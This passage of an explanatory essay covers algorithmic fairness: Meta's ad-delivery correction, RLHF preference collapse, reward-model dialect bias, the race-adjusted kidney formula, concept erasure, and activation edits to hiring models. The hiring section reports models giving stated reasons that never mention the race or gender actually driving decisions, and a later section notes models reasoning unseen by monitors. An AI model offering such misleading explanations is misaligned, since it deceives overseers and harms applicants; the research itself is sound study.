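Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet these targets without showing housing ads to more people. If an ad is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women receive equal numbers of impressions, so the ad's variance would be zero if the eligible audience were also half men and half women. The targets also count every ad equally, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could bring the smallest 81% of ads within the limit and leave most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta did this.

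To see what VRS does in practice, they ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products and services such as golf, hair care, education and insurance. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches VRS on. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget.

VRS did what the settlement required. In the 18 pairs used to study race, the variance was above 10% for every ad without VRS and below 10% for every ad with it. The gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases without VRS. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated its make-up by averaging the results of the VRS ads. This may make those ads look somewhat closer to their goal than they were.

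However, ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. The researchers also checked whether any group gained, using the hair-care ad, which normally reached mostly Black users and women. In four of six tests, both groups in the comparison saw less of the ad with VRS, which is levelling down. That evidence comes from one product and a few small campaigns. The two ads in each pair also went to different random audiences, so competition from other advertisers could have affected individual results.

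Some loss of reach may be unavoidable when ads cost more to show to one group than to another. Suppose it costs 2 cents to show an ad to a man and 4 cents to show it to a woman. A $20 budget can buy 1,000 impressions if they all go to men, but only 333 for each group if men and women must receive equal numbers. The total falls by a third, while impressions for women rise from zero to 333.

Imana and colleagues therefore compared VRS with a simpler method, running a separate campaign with an equal budget for each of four groups: Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the simpler method reached more people in every group for the same money, so the costs of VRS seem to come partly from Meta's design rather than from the aim of reducing disparities. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, though. At the prices in the example, $10 for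 each sex would buy 500 impressions for men and 250 for women.

The settlement's targets covered only housing ads. Meta had also voluntarily applied VRS to job and credit ads, where it had less effect. When the researchers labelled the hair-care ad as a housing ad, 43% to 44% of the people it reached were Black. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without VRS.

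Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that VRS also ignores disparities in housing ads based on characteristics such as disability and national origin, or on combinations such as race and gender together. VRS could therefore miss the fairness gerrymandering that Kearns and colleagues described, such as an ad that reaches very few Black women.

Imana and colleagues also suggest changing the objective by letting users turn off predictions of relevance for housing, job and credit ads while keeping them for other products. In the first job-ad example, women's lower likelihood of clicking would then no longer reduce the value of showing them the ad. Price differences would remain, so this change alone would not have fixed the disparity in Lambrecht and Tucker's ad.

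### After the settlement

The court order requiring Meta to run VRS and report on it applied only during the settlement's term, which was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the term was extended, Meta is now free to change the system or switch it off. It is unclear whether Meta has done so. Its *Discriminatory Practices* policy still requires US advertisers to declare housing, job and finance ads and use approved targeting options, but the experiments by Ali and colleagues show why restricting targeting is not enough.

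The Justice Department's promise not to sue over the same allegations also ends with the term. However, the department permanently gave up the claims it had in June 2022, so a new case would probably have to concern what Meta has done since.

### When a 60% preference becomes a 98% answer

Language models can amplify small differences in a similar way. Companies commonly train them using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. The company then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

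Suppose people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 by 60 to 40. The usual formula connects preferences to rewards, written r₁ and r₂, as follows:

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

This equals 60% only when the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. A reward model that learns this difference represents people's preferences exactly.

The language model's training then maximises

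average reward − β × Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Suppose the model initially gives each answer half the time, β is 0.1 and answer 2 has a reward of zero.

| How often the model gives answer 1 | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
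|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.203 | 0 | 0.203 |
| 60% | 0.243 | 0.002 | 0.241 |
| 98.3% | 0.399 | 0.061 | 0.338 |
| 100% | 0.405 | 0.069 | 0.336 |

The total is highest when the model gives answer 1 about 98% of the time. In general, the best probabilities are proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Dividing by β = 0.1 multiplies the difference in reward by ten, so preferences of 1.5 to 1 become odds of 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1. Training that stops early would shift the model less.

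*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao et al., 2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse". Better data on preferences would not prevent it. Setting β to 1 would give the right result in this example, but only because the starting model gave each answer equally often. If that model had given answer 1 80% of the time, training with β at 1 would raise the figure to 86% instead of lowering it to 60%.

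Their repair, preference matching, changes the objective. In its basic form, it replaces the penalty with a bonus of −ln π(y), which is larger for answers the model gives less often. If the model gives answer 1 in 60% of cases and answer 2 in 40%, answer 1 receives a reward of 0.405 and a bonus of 0.511, for a total of 0.916. Answer 2 receives no reward but a bonus of 0.916, so the model gains nothing by favouring either. Because a bonus for rare answers could also encourage nonsense, Xiao and colleagues developed a conditional version for natural language.

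Matching preferences is not always desirable. If 40% of people choose an answer because they are mistaken about a fact, a model shouldn't repeat their mistake 40% of the time. Matching also satisfies fewer users overall when the split reflects two groups with different tastes. If 60% of users prefer answer 1, a model that gives it 98% of the time satisfies about 60% of users, while a model that gives it to a random 60% satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The minority gets its preferred answer much more often, but the majority loses more in total than the minority gains. If a model can infer what a particular user wants, using that would serve both groups better than choosing at random.

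### Reward models that score dialects differently

So far we have assumed that the reward model represents people's preferences accurately, but real reward models can be biased too. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American English and mainstream English. The models' accuracy in predicting which answers people preferred was about 4% lower on average for the African American English texts. The models also often scored those texts lower than the mainstream versions, and favoured replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American English. A language model trained on such scores would learn to do the same, which may contribute to the covert dialect bias that Hofmann and colleagues found in finished models.

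More recent tests show a less consistent bias. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compares the scores that reward models give to paired texts in Standard American English and African American English. If the scores depended only on meaning, the average difference would be zero. Most models scored one dialect higher overall, but for every model, which dialect scored higher varied by topic. An overall average can therefore hide bias. A model that scores one dialect 0.3 points higher on half of all topics, and the other 0.3 points higher on the rest, would appear neutral.

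Further training did not reliably solve the problem. In one family of reward models, the average difference was +0.41 when developers started from a basic version of the language model Llama and −0.19 when they started from a version trained to follow instructions, so the bias reversed instead of disappearing. Reward scales vary, but 0.41 is almost the same as the difference in the example above. With the same scale and penalty, a model that began by using two dialects equally could end up using one of them 98% of the time.

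When the researchers had reward models score words and word fragments individually, those found only in the dialect texts scored 0.55 points higher on average than those found only in the standard texts. This counts against the obvious suspicion that the models penalise particular dialect words. A developer who tested only vocabulary would have concluded that the models favoured dialect speakers, and would have missed how the same models scored whole texts.

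## Can bias be removed from inside the model?

A developer who retrains a reward model until its scores for two dialects match may never learn which of its billions of weights caused the difference. Another approach is to find the part of the model that causes the bias and remove it. This is easiest when the model is short enough to read, like the formula American doctors used for two decades to estimate kidney function.

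### The race term in a kidney formula

Kidneys filter a waste product called creatinine out of the blood. Doctors use the amount left in a blood sample to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, which measures how fast the kidneys filter. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. In 1999, researchers modified the eGFR equation to adjust the results of Black patients. They relied on studies with few Black patients and on a false theory about creatinine levels, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). The adjustment raised a Black patient's eGFR by about 16% to 18%, the medical news site ConsultantLive reports.

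American patients with advanced kidney disease can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Suppose a white woman and a Black woman are the same age and have the same blood test result. The equation gives the white woman an eGFR of 18, so she can start waiting. Adding 16% gives the Black woman 20.9, so she can't start until her unadjusted figure falls to 17.2.

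The race term was a single number in a published equation, so anyone could see it, but deleting it would not have made the equation accurate. Lesley Inker and colleagues published a replacement in 2021 and compared three versions of the equation with directly measured kidney filtration rates.

| Equation | Typical error for Black patients | Typical error for other patients |
|---|---|---|
| With the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
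| With the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The other numbers in the old equation were chosen to work with the race term, so deleting only that term made the error larger. Refitting the whole equation spread the error across both groups. Whether the remaining error helps or harms a patient depends on the decision being made. A low estimate gets someone onto a transplant list sooner, but it could also lead a doctor to withhold a drug that requires healthy kidneys.

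In 2021, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the refitted equation, which uses creatinine, age and sex. The national transplant network has required race-neutral estimates since 27 July 2022. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared the two years before that date with the two years after. (The last row covers one year on each side.)

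| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black candidates who joined the list before starting dialysis | 25.4% | 28.6% |
| Black candidates who qualified for waiting time through dialysis | 63.1% | 51.7% |
| Share of all kidney transplants that went to Black patients | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| Black candidates' chance of a deceased donor's kidney within a year | 23.7% | 26.9% |

Dialysis uses a machine or a fluid to do the work of failed kidneys. The first two changes are what one would expect if more Black patients were qualifying on a blood test, before their kidneys failed. The evidence that the new equation led to more transplants is weaker. The chance of a transplant within a year rose about as much for Asian candidates, from 18.0% to 21.3%. The death rate on the waiting list fell by 17% for Black candidates and by 19% for white candidates.

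A second policy overlaps with these figures. The new equation affected only future estimates, so the transplant network ordered hospitals to search old records for Black patients who would have qualified earlier without the race term, and to credit them with the lost waiting time. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* dates this policy to 5 January 2023.

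By June 2025, 21,119 patients had received a credit, and the median credit was 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's (2026) summary of a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. When the policy began, the transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings for Black candidates and did not change significantly for other candidates. Both rates then declined slowly at the same pace. This comparison is more convincing than a before-and-after count because the other candidates were exposed to most of the same changes in the transplant system.

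Fewer than a third of Black candidates received a credit for waiting time. Some had never seen a kidney doctor before their kidneys failed, so they had no old test results to correct. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 104 of 274 eligible patients at one hospital lacked the necessary laboratory records, and only 109 received a credit.

### A gender direction in word vectors

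No weight in a learned model is labeled "race" or "gender", so researchers first have to find where the model represents such attributes. They began with word vectors, which language software used widely in the 2010s. A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that a program learns for a word from the other words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar ways get similar lists.

Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), in *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?*, examined vectors learned from Google News articles. The title is an analogy that the vectors produced. To remove such associations, the researchers subtracted "he" from "she", "man" from "woman", and so on for ten pairs of words. They then calculated the direction that these differences had most in common, written g. For every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they removed the part of the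 vector that lay along that direction:

w′ = w − (w · g)g

Suppose a vector has only two numbers, the first of which measures gender, and "nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8). The edit changes it to (0, 0.8), and the researchers then rescale it to the standard length. Words such as "grandmother" kept their gender, but the researchers adjusted pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" to make both equally close to every neutral word. Before the edit, 19% of 150 analogies were judged to be stereotypes by most of the crowd workers who reviewed them, compared with 6% afterwards.

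Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that most of the bias remained after the edit. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" in the original vectors and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", and used an algorithm to sort their edited vectors into two clusters by similarity, without using any gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on the edited vectors of 1,000 words correctly predicted the original leaning of 89% of 4,000 others.

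The edit had moved "nurse" away from "she" but left it close to words such as "receptionist" and "caregiver", which had also started on the female side. A program could therefore still infer a word's gender association from its neighbours, much as a bank can infer an applicant's group from her postcode. Bolukbasi's team had checked for bias along the direction they had removed, where none could remain.

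Language models have since replaced fixed word vectors with representations that depend on the whole sentence, so this method is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers still look for directions, but they now better understand what removing one achieves.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Nora Belrose and colleagues supplied much of that account in *LEACE* (2023), which stands for least-squares concept erasure. Let X be the numbers that represent a person or a text, and let Z be the group. The method edits X until

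Cov(X′, Z) = 0

so the edited numbers have no covariance with group. With two groups, this means that both have the same average on every feature. A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, then can't predict group with a lower average loss than a model that ignores the features and makes the same prediction for everyone. Researchers call this property linear guardedness.

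The edit is simplest when the software knows each person's group:

X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z])

Here Σ_XZ is the covariance between features and group membership, Σ_ZZ is the variance of group membership, and E[Z] is the average of Z. The ⁺ marks a form of division. Suppose two groups of equal size average 7 and 3 on some feature. The formula subtracts 2 from everyone in the first group and adds 2 to everyone in the second, so both average 5.

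The usual version doesn't need to know a new person's group. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives it in the form

r(x) = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ)

where μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance of the features. Reading from the right, the software subtracts the average and rescales the features so that they all vary equally and none are correlated. P keeps only the part along which the groups differ. The software then reverses the rescaling and subtracts the result from the original numbers.

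The rescaling limits the damage to other information. Suppose the groups' averages differ by 1 on each of two uncorrelated features, with variances of 100 and 1. Removing the direction as Bolukbasi's team did equalises the averages but changes people's feature values by an average squared distance of about 50. LEACE also equalises the averages, but with an average squared change of about 2, because it relies mostly on the less variable feature to estimate how far someone lies along the group direction. No other linear edit of this kind achieves the same guarantee with a smaller change.

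Features can still reveal group membership when the groups' averages are equal. Suppose that, after the edit, a third of group A has a value of 0 on some feature and the rest have 6, while everyone in group B has 4. Both groups average 4, so the guarantee holds, yet the non-linear rule "anyone without a 4 is in group A" classifies everyone correctly. Even without that rule, a random member of A has a higher value than a random member of B two-thirds of the time. The guarantee allows this because it covers average loss, not every use of a linear score. Neural networks are non-linear, so if engineers erase information about group membership from one layer, later layers may recover it.

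Information about group can also reappear once people are divided by the outcome the model predicts. In the lending example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B repay. Suppose a feature averages 6 for A's repayers and 1 for A's defaulters, and 7 for B's repayers and 2 for B's defaulters. Both groups then average 4 overall, but B's average is one point higher than A's among repayers and also among defaulters.

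| | Repayers | Defaulters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 |
| Group B | 7 | 2 | 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 2 = 4 |

The groups have the same overall average for the feature, but among repayers alone, or defaulters alone, a linear model can use it to help tell the groups apart. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasing group information overall from erasing it within each category of the task. For engineers, choosing between the two is much like choosing between demographic parity and equalised odds as the fairness standard.

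Erasure can also remove information the model needs. If group and repayment are correlated, removing whatever predicts group tends to remove some of what predicts repayment. A later method, SPLINCE, keeps LEACE's guarantee and also preserves the covariance between the features and the task label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives both methods from one set of constraints. Other researchers try to make the representation fully independent of group, which would also stop non-linear models from predicting group. Adversarial debiasing has a similar aim, but it depends on the adversary being able to find whatever information remains.

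### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Erasure requires examples labelled by group, and it removes a direction without showing what else that direction does. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have tried to find parts of a model that people can recognise.

At each layer, a language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Reading them one at a time has often been unhelpful, because a single artificial neuron can respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in one image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore train a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of features:

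activations = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

Each d is the direction of one feature in a large dictionary, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes most of the f values to zero, so only a few features describe any one word. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. They can then remove, or "ablate", the feature by setting its f to zero and leaving the other f values unchanged.

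Samuel Marks and colleagues used this method in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) on a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies. They trained it on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it could succeed by learning either profession or gender. A classifier that learned only gender would be right every time on that data, but only half the time on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

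The researchers inspected the features that most affected the classifier's decisions. They ablated one that detected words related to women in women's biographies, but kept one that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). Removing the gender features made the classifier do much better on the balanced set, even though the researchers used no balanced data to make the change. Someone comparing outputs would have needed balanced data even to notice the problem.

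*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the test with three language models and a faster way of finding the features. Its classifiers identified professions about as accurately as those using Marks and colleagues' method, and their gender leakage was close to the 50% expected by chance. This confirms that the approach works on this task, but the bias here is unusually easy to remove, because gender is irrelevant by design and a person can easily tell a gender feature from a nursing feature. A feature for "long career gap" in a hiring model would be harder to judge.

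The dictionary must also contain the feature to be removed. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) compares an ordinary sparse autoencoder with one given extra training on specialised text. On the same profession task, the specialised version revealed features for gendered pronouns and names that did not appear with the ordinary one. Whatever a dictionary misses stays in the error term, where it can still affect the classifier's decision.

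### Editing a hiring model while it runs

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Marks (2025) went on to test whether internal edits could help in a realistic use of language models, choosing job applicants to interview. They gave each model 111 real résumés for information technology jobs, each under different names suggesting a Black or white man or woman, and measured the difference in how often the model recommended an interview.

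The researchers first tried telling the models not to discriminate, using four instructions that ranged from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. In a simple test, this kept the gap between Black and white candidates to about 2 percentage points or less in four models that anyone can download: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3.

The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The instructions against bias stayed the same, but all four models now favoured Black candidates, and the gap for Mistral rose to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Gender gaps favoured women and were usually smaller. Removing Meta's language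 about diversity made little difference, and descriptions of General Motors and Palantir had similar effects.

Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap in one setting, but it returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' written reasons didn't reveal the bias. In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Tamika Williams", writing that her long technical and military experience made up for a poorly formatted résumé. It rejected "Todd Baker", whose résumé was identical, citing an outdated format and mostly military experience. The researchers found 63 résumés for which changing the name or pronoun reversed the decision, and none of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender.

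For the internal edit, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of artificial texts about decisions such as hiring and lending. They averaged a model's activations on texts about white people and on texts about Black people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, after adjusting for how much each activation varies. Then they calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along u. As the model read a résumé, the software moved its activations, v, to that midpoint:

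v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If texts about the two groups averaged 7 and 3 along the direction, the software would move a résumé at 6.2 to the midpoint, 5. It did this for race and gender at every word fragment and in every layer. The researchers chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero had earlier left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5. It also worked when the résumés had no names but listed membership in an alumni group at a historically Black institution, such as Howard University, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Since the direction came from texts unrelated to those universities, the models had probably been inferring race from the affiliation.

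The edit's side effects varied by model. The table shows how often each model recommended an interview in the realistic setting and how it scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Interview rate before | Interview rate after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | 75.7% | 75.2% |
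| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. That can't fully explain the last row, where the interview rate rose by 13.5 points. Closing a 12-point racial gap, the largest in their main results, by raising the lower rate would increase the average by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add another 6. The edit must therefore also have made that model more lenient, and an employer would have to readjust its standards after installing it.

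Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan had less success in a 2025 study. They erased information about race from two smaller models, which roughly halved the bias, but the edit worked poorly when they changed the wording of the prompt. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a direction in this way is the special case of LEACE in which the activations average zero, vary equally and are uncorrelated, so the edit guarantees at most that linear information is gone. Editing every layer gives a model fewer chances to reconstruct the deleted information, but doesn't rule it out.

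### When the model needs the information

This kind of edit suits hiring because an applicant's race should not affect whether she gets an interview, but medical predictions sometimes should account for race. The diabetes model that left out race underestimated many Asian patients' risk, and a model that used race would do the same if engineers successfully erased that information. A company might use the same language model to screen applicants and to answer an employee's question about sickle-cell disease. It would want to switch the edit off for the medical question, so someone would have to decide which tasks justify using information about a person's group.

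Erasure also does not change the target variable. If engineers had erased race from the hospital model that predicted costs instead of illness, the model would still have given low scores to sick patients who had received little care.

Internal edits also have to be checked by comparing outputs. Karvonen and Marks judged theirs by interview rates, and Li judged the kidney equation by who joined the waiting list and who got a transplant. They found what to change by looking inside, but they needed these results to see whether the change had helped anyone. Karvonen and Marks's paired résumés differed only in signs of race and gender, so a model that passed might still undervalue a kind of work experience that one group is more likely to have, which the edit was not designed to correct.

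Most organisations can't make such edits. Karvonen and Marks edited only the four models with downloadable weights, because the makers of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini don't give customers access to the models' activations. An employer that uses one of these three models has to rely on the provider to make the edit and keep it working when the model changes.

### How much of a model can anyone read?

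A complete account of how a model reaches its decisions would settle some of these doubts, since engineers could use it to check whether race could still affect a decision. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards such an account by breaking models down into understandable parts. In December 2026 the team announced that it had shifted its priorities to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A full account has proved difficult, although tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are making progress. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

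One reason for the change is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. An auditor may therefore learn less than before from a model's stated reasons, which already left out race and gender in the hiring experiments.

Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring the results. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated things, and that people can now understand most neurons in even the largest models directly, though he presents this as a working hypothesis.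 If he is right, engineers could look for gender in the model itself, without depending on a sparse autoencoder that may miss it. They would still need to work out how thousands of readable neurons combine to reject a particular applicant.

Karvonen and Marks tried to predict bias from a model's internals. They looked for race and gender features that affected the model's yes-or-no answer in the simple test, where its outputs seemed fair. Models with more of these features seemed to show more bias once the researchers added realistic details. But they tested only a few models and could have analysed the data in many ways, so they drew no firm conclusion. When they tried to predict which of the four anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent.

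## Do ethics and law ask for equal results or for unbiased reasons?

Even if we fully understood a model's reasoning, we would not necessarily know whether every bias in it wrongs someone. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants and approves everyone with at least 60 points. Its model has learned to take 5 points from every woman because she is a woman. Ruth's score falls from 80 to 75, and she still gets a loan. Nadia's falls from 50 to 45, and she would have been refused anyway. Cara's falls from 62 to 57, so she is refused a loan that she would have received as a man. The bias clearly wrongs Cara. Whether it also wrongs Ruth and Nadia, whose loan decisions it did not change, depends on what makes discrimination wrong.

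### Right results and fair procedures

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls sorted procedures by whether people can say what the right result is without knowing how anyone reached it. When friends share a cake, the right result is equal slices, and they can get it by having whoever cuts the cake take the last piece. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice. A criminal trial also has a right result, which is to convict the defendant only if he committed the crime, but no rules of evidence can guarantee it. Rawls called this imperfect procedural justice. When people freely make fair bets, nobody can say beforehand how much money each should end up with, and whatever they end up with is fair because the bets were fair. He called this pure procedural justice.

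Measures such as equal opportunity treat a loan decision like a trial, which has a correct result. They take the recorded outcome as the correct result and count how often the bank misses it for each group. This doesn't work for a choice between two equally good candidates for one scholarship. Either result is acceptable, so the result can't show whether the committee drew lots or preferred the man because he was a man. If men kept winning over a long series of such choices, the unequal results might be evidence of bias, but the unfairness would lie in how the committee chose.

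If a judge convicts a guilty man because of his race, most people would call the trial unfair even though the verdict is correct. Ruth and Nadia could make a similar complaint about the bank.

### Harm or disrespect

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defends a harm-based account in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014). He argues that wrongful discrimination is wrong because it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it, and that harm matters more when it falls on people who are already badly off. On this view, the bank wronged Cara but probably not Ruth or Nadia. The account also explains why discrimination without prejudice can be serious. For example, the health-cost algorithm deprived Black patients of care, which didn't require anyone to think less of them.

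Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect for someone as a person. This can mean giving her interests less weight than other people's, or ignoring her capacity to make her own choices. If the bank's staff had added the deduction because they cared less about women, they would have wronged all three applicants, including Ruth, who might never find out. Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, given its social meaning, regardless of what anyone intended. A sign saying that women need five extra points would plainly demean them, but it is less clear whether a deduction hidden among a model's weights would.

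Disrespect is also hard to find in a model that learned the deduction from data, because the model has no attitude towards women. The disrespect would have to come from people, such as engineers who didn't bother to check for bias or managers who found the deduction and kept it. Two banks could therefore use identical models while only one treats women with disrespect. If so, measuring a model's internals can't establish this kind of wrong by itself.

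Both accounts imply that the bank should remove the deduction, since it can't know in advance which women will be near the threshold. They disagree here only about who has a complaint. But they could disagree about whether a bias is objectionable at all if it could never affect a decision. For example, if all scores were whole numbers and the threshold were 59.5, a deduction of 0.4 points would never change the outcome. A harm theorist would have little to object to, unless knowing about the deduction upset people. Someone who cares about disrespect could still object if an engineer had added it on purpose.

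### Does a score have to mean the same thing for everyone?

Philosophers have also asked whether failing an output measure makes a model unfair or only suggests that something may be wrong. In 2021 Brian Hedden argued that, of the common measures, only calibration within groups is necessary for fairness. He imagines people who each hold a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. They are randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%.

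Suppose room A has 12 coins labelled 75% and 8 labelled 12.5%, while room B has 10 labelled 60% and 10 labelled 40%. On average, the results would be as follows.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Predicted heads, out of those that land heads | 9 of 10 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Predicted heads, out of those that land tails | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
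| Land heads, out of those predicted heads | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The program fails demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity, even though the rooms have the same base rate. Yet nobody in either room seems to have a complaint. The program uses all the relevant information perfectly and doesn't base its predictions on which room someone is in. Its scores are also calibrated, because coins labelled 60% land heads 60% of the time in either room.

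According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hedden argues for calibration because without it the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups. He regards this as treating people differently because of their group.

The coin example is more convincing about predictions than about decisions. If someone had secretly loaded the coins against the people in room B and then fined everyone whose coin landed tails, the program's predictions would still be perfect, and the unfairness would lie in the loading and the fines. Calibration also isn't enough for fairness. In the lending example, a bank could give everyone in group B a score of 40%, the group's base rate. The scores would be calibrated, but with a threshold of 50% the bank would refuse all 400 creditworthy people in the group.

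Lily Hu challenges the claim that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone. Suppose 70% of people with a score of 70% repay their loans in both group A and group B. If 80% of the salaried people with that score repay but only 60% of the self-employed do, the score still means something different for each type of worker. Hu points out that only a perfectly accurate model could be calibrated for every possible group.

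If Hedden replied that only certain groups matter, such as races and sexes, he would need a reason for choosing them. That reason would have to come from history or a theory of discrimination, because the meaning of a score doesn't supply one. This problem doesn't arise for coins because, unlike a credit score, each label contains everything anyone could know about the coin's chances.

Benjamin Eva proposes a different measure, base rate tracking, which requires differences between groups' average scores to match the differences in their base rates. He relies on the intuition that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The encyclopedia questions whether everyone shares this intuition, since people generally think it fair that airports screen every passenger's bags, even though some passengers pose more risk than others. A terrible model can also easily satisfy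 base rate tracking. If half of each group repaid, a model that gave every repayer a 0% chance of repaying and every defaulter a 100% chance would pass.

### Unequal errors as evidence of unequal concern

Other philosophers start from how decision-makers weigh mistakes. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman argues that predictive parity concerns what people should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness mainly concerns how they should treat him. She therefore compares groups by their ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS raised about 1.5 false alarms for each reoffender it missed among Black defendants (805 to 532), but about 0.8 among white defendants (349 to 461).

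A difference like this could mean that officials are more willing to jail a harmless Black defendant than a harmless white one to prevent the same amount of crime. Hellman treats the difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof. Babic and Johnson King reach a similar conclusion, arguing that because a fair decision-maker cares equally about each group, unequal ratios are prima facie evidence of unfairness, which a good explanation can overcome.

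The coins provide such an explanation. Room A has three false positives for each false negative and room B has one, although the program used the same threshold in both rooms. The ratios differ only because the rooms contain different mixtures of coins. If the labels covered the full range from 0% to 100%, someone could often equalise the ratios by using a different threshold in each room, but that would mean accepting a greater risk of a false alarm in one room than in the other. Forcing the ratios to match can therefore introduce the unequal concern the measure is meant to detect. It is safer to treat a gap as a reason to ask how officials chose the threshold and why the groups' risks are distributed differently.

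Lazar and Stone's test depends more on what the designers could have done. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the designers could improve it for that group without an unreasonable loss of accuracy for others. The program in the coin example is correct for 80% of room A and only 60% of room B, but it passes because nobody could do better. The smile detector that missed more women's smiles would fail, because its engineer could collect more pictures of women. The test gives developers a clear task, although people will disagree about which losses are reasonable.

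### Can anyone separate sex from its correlates?

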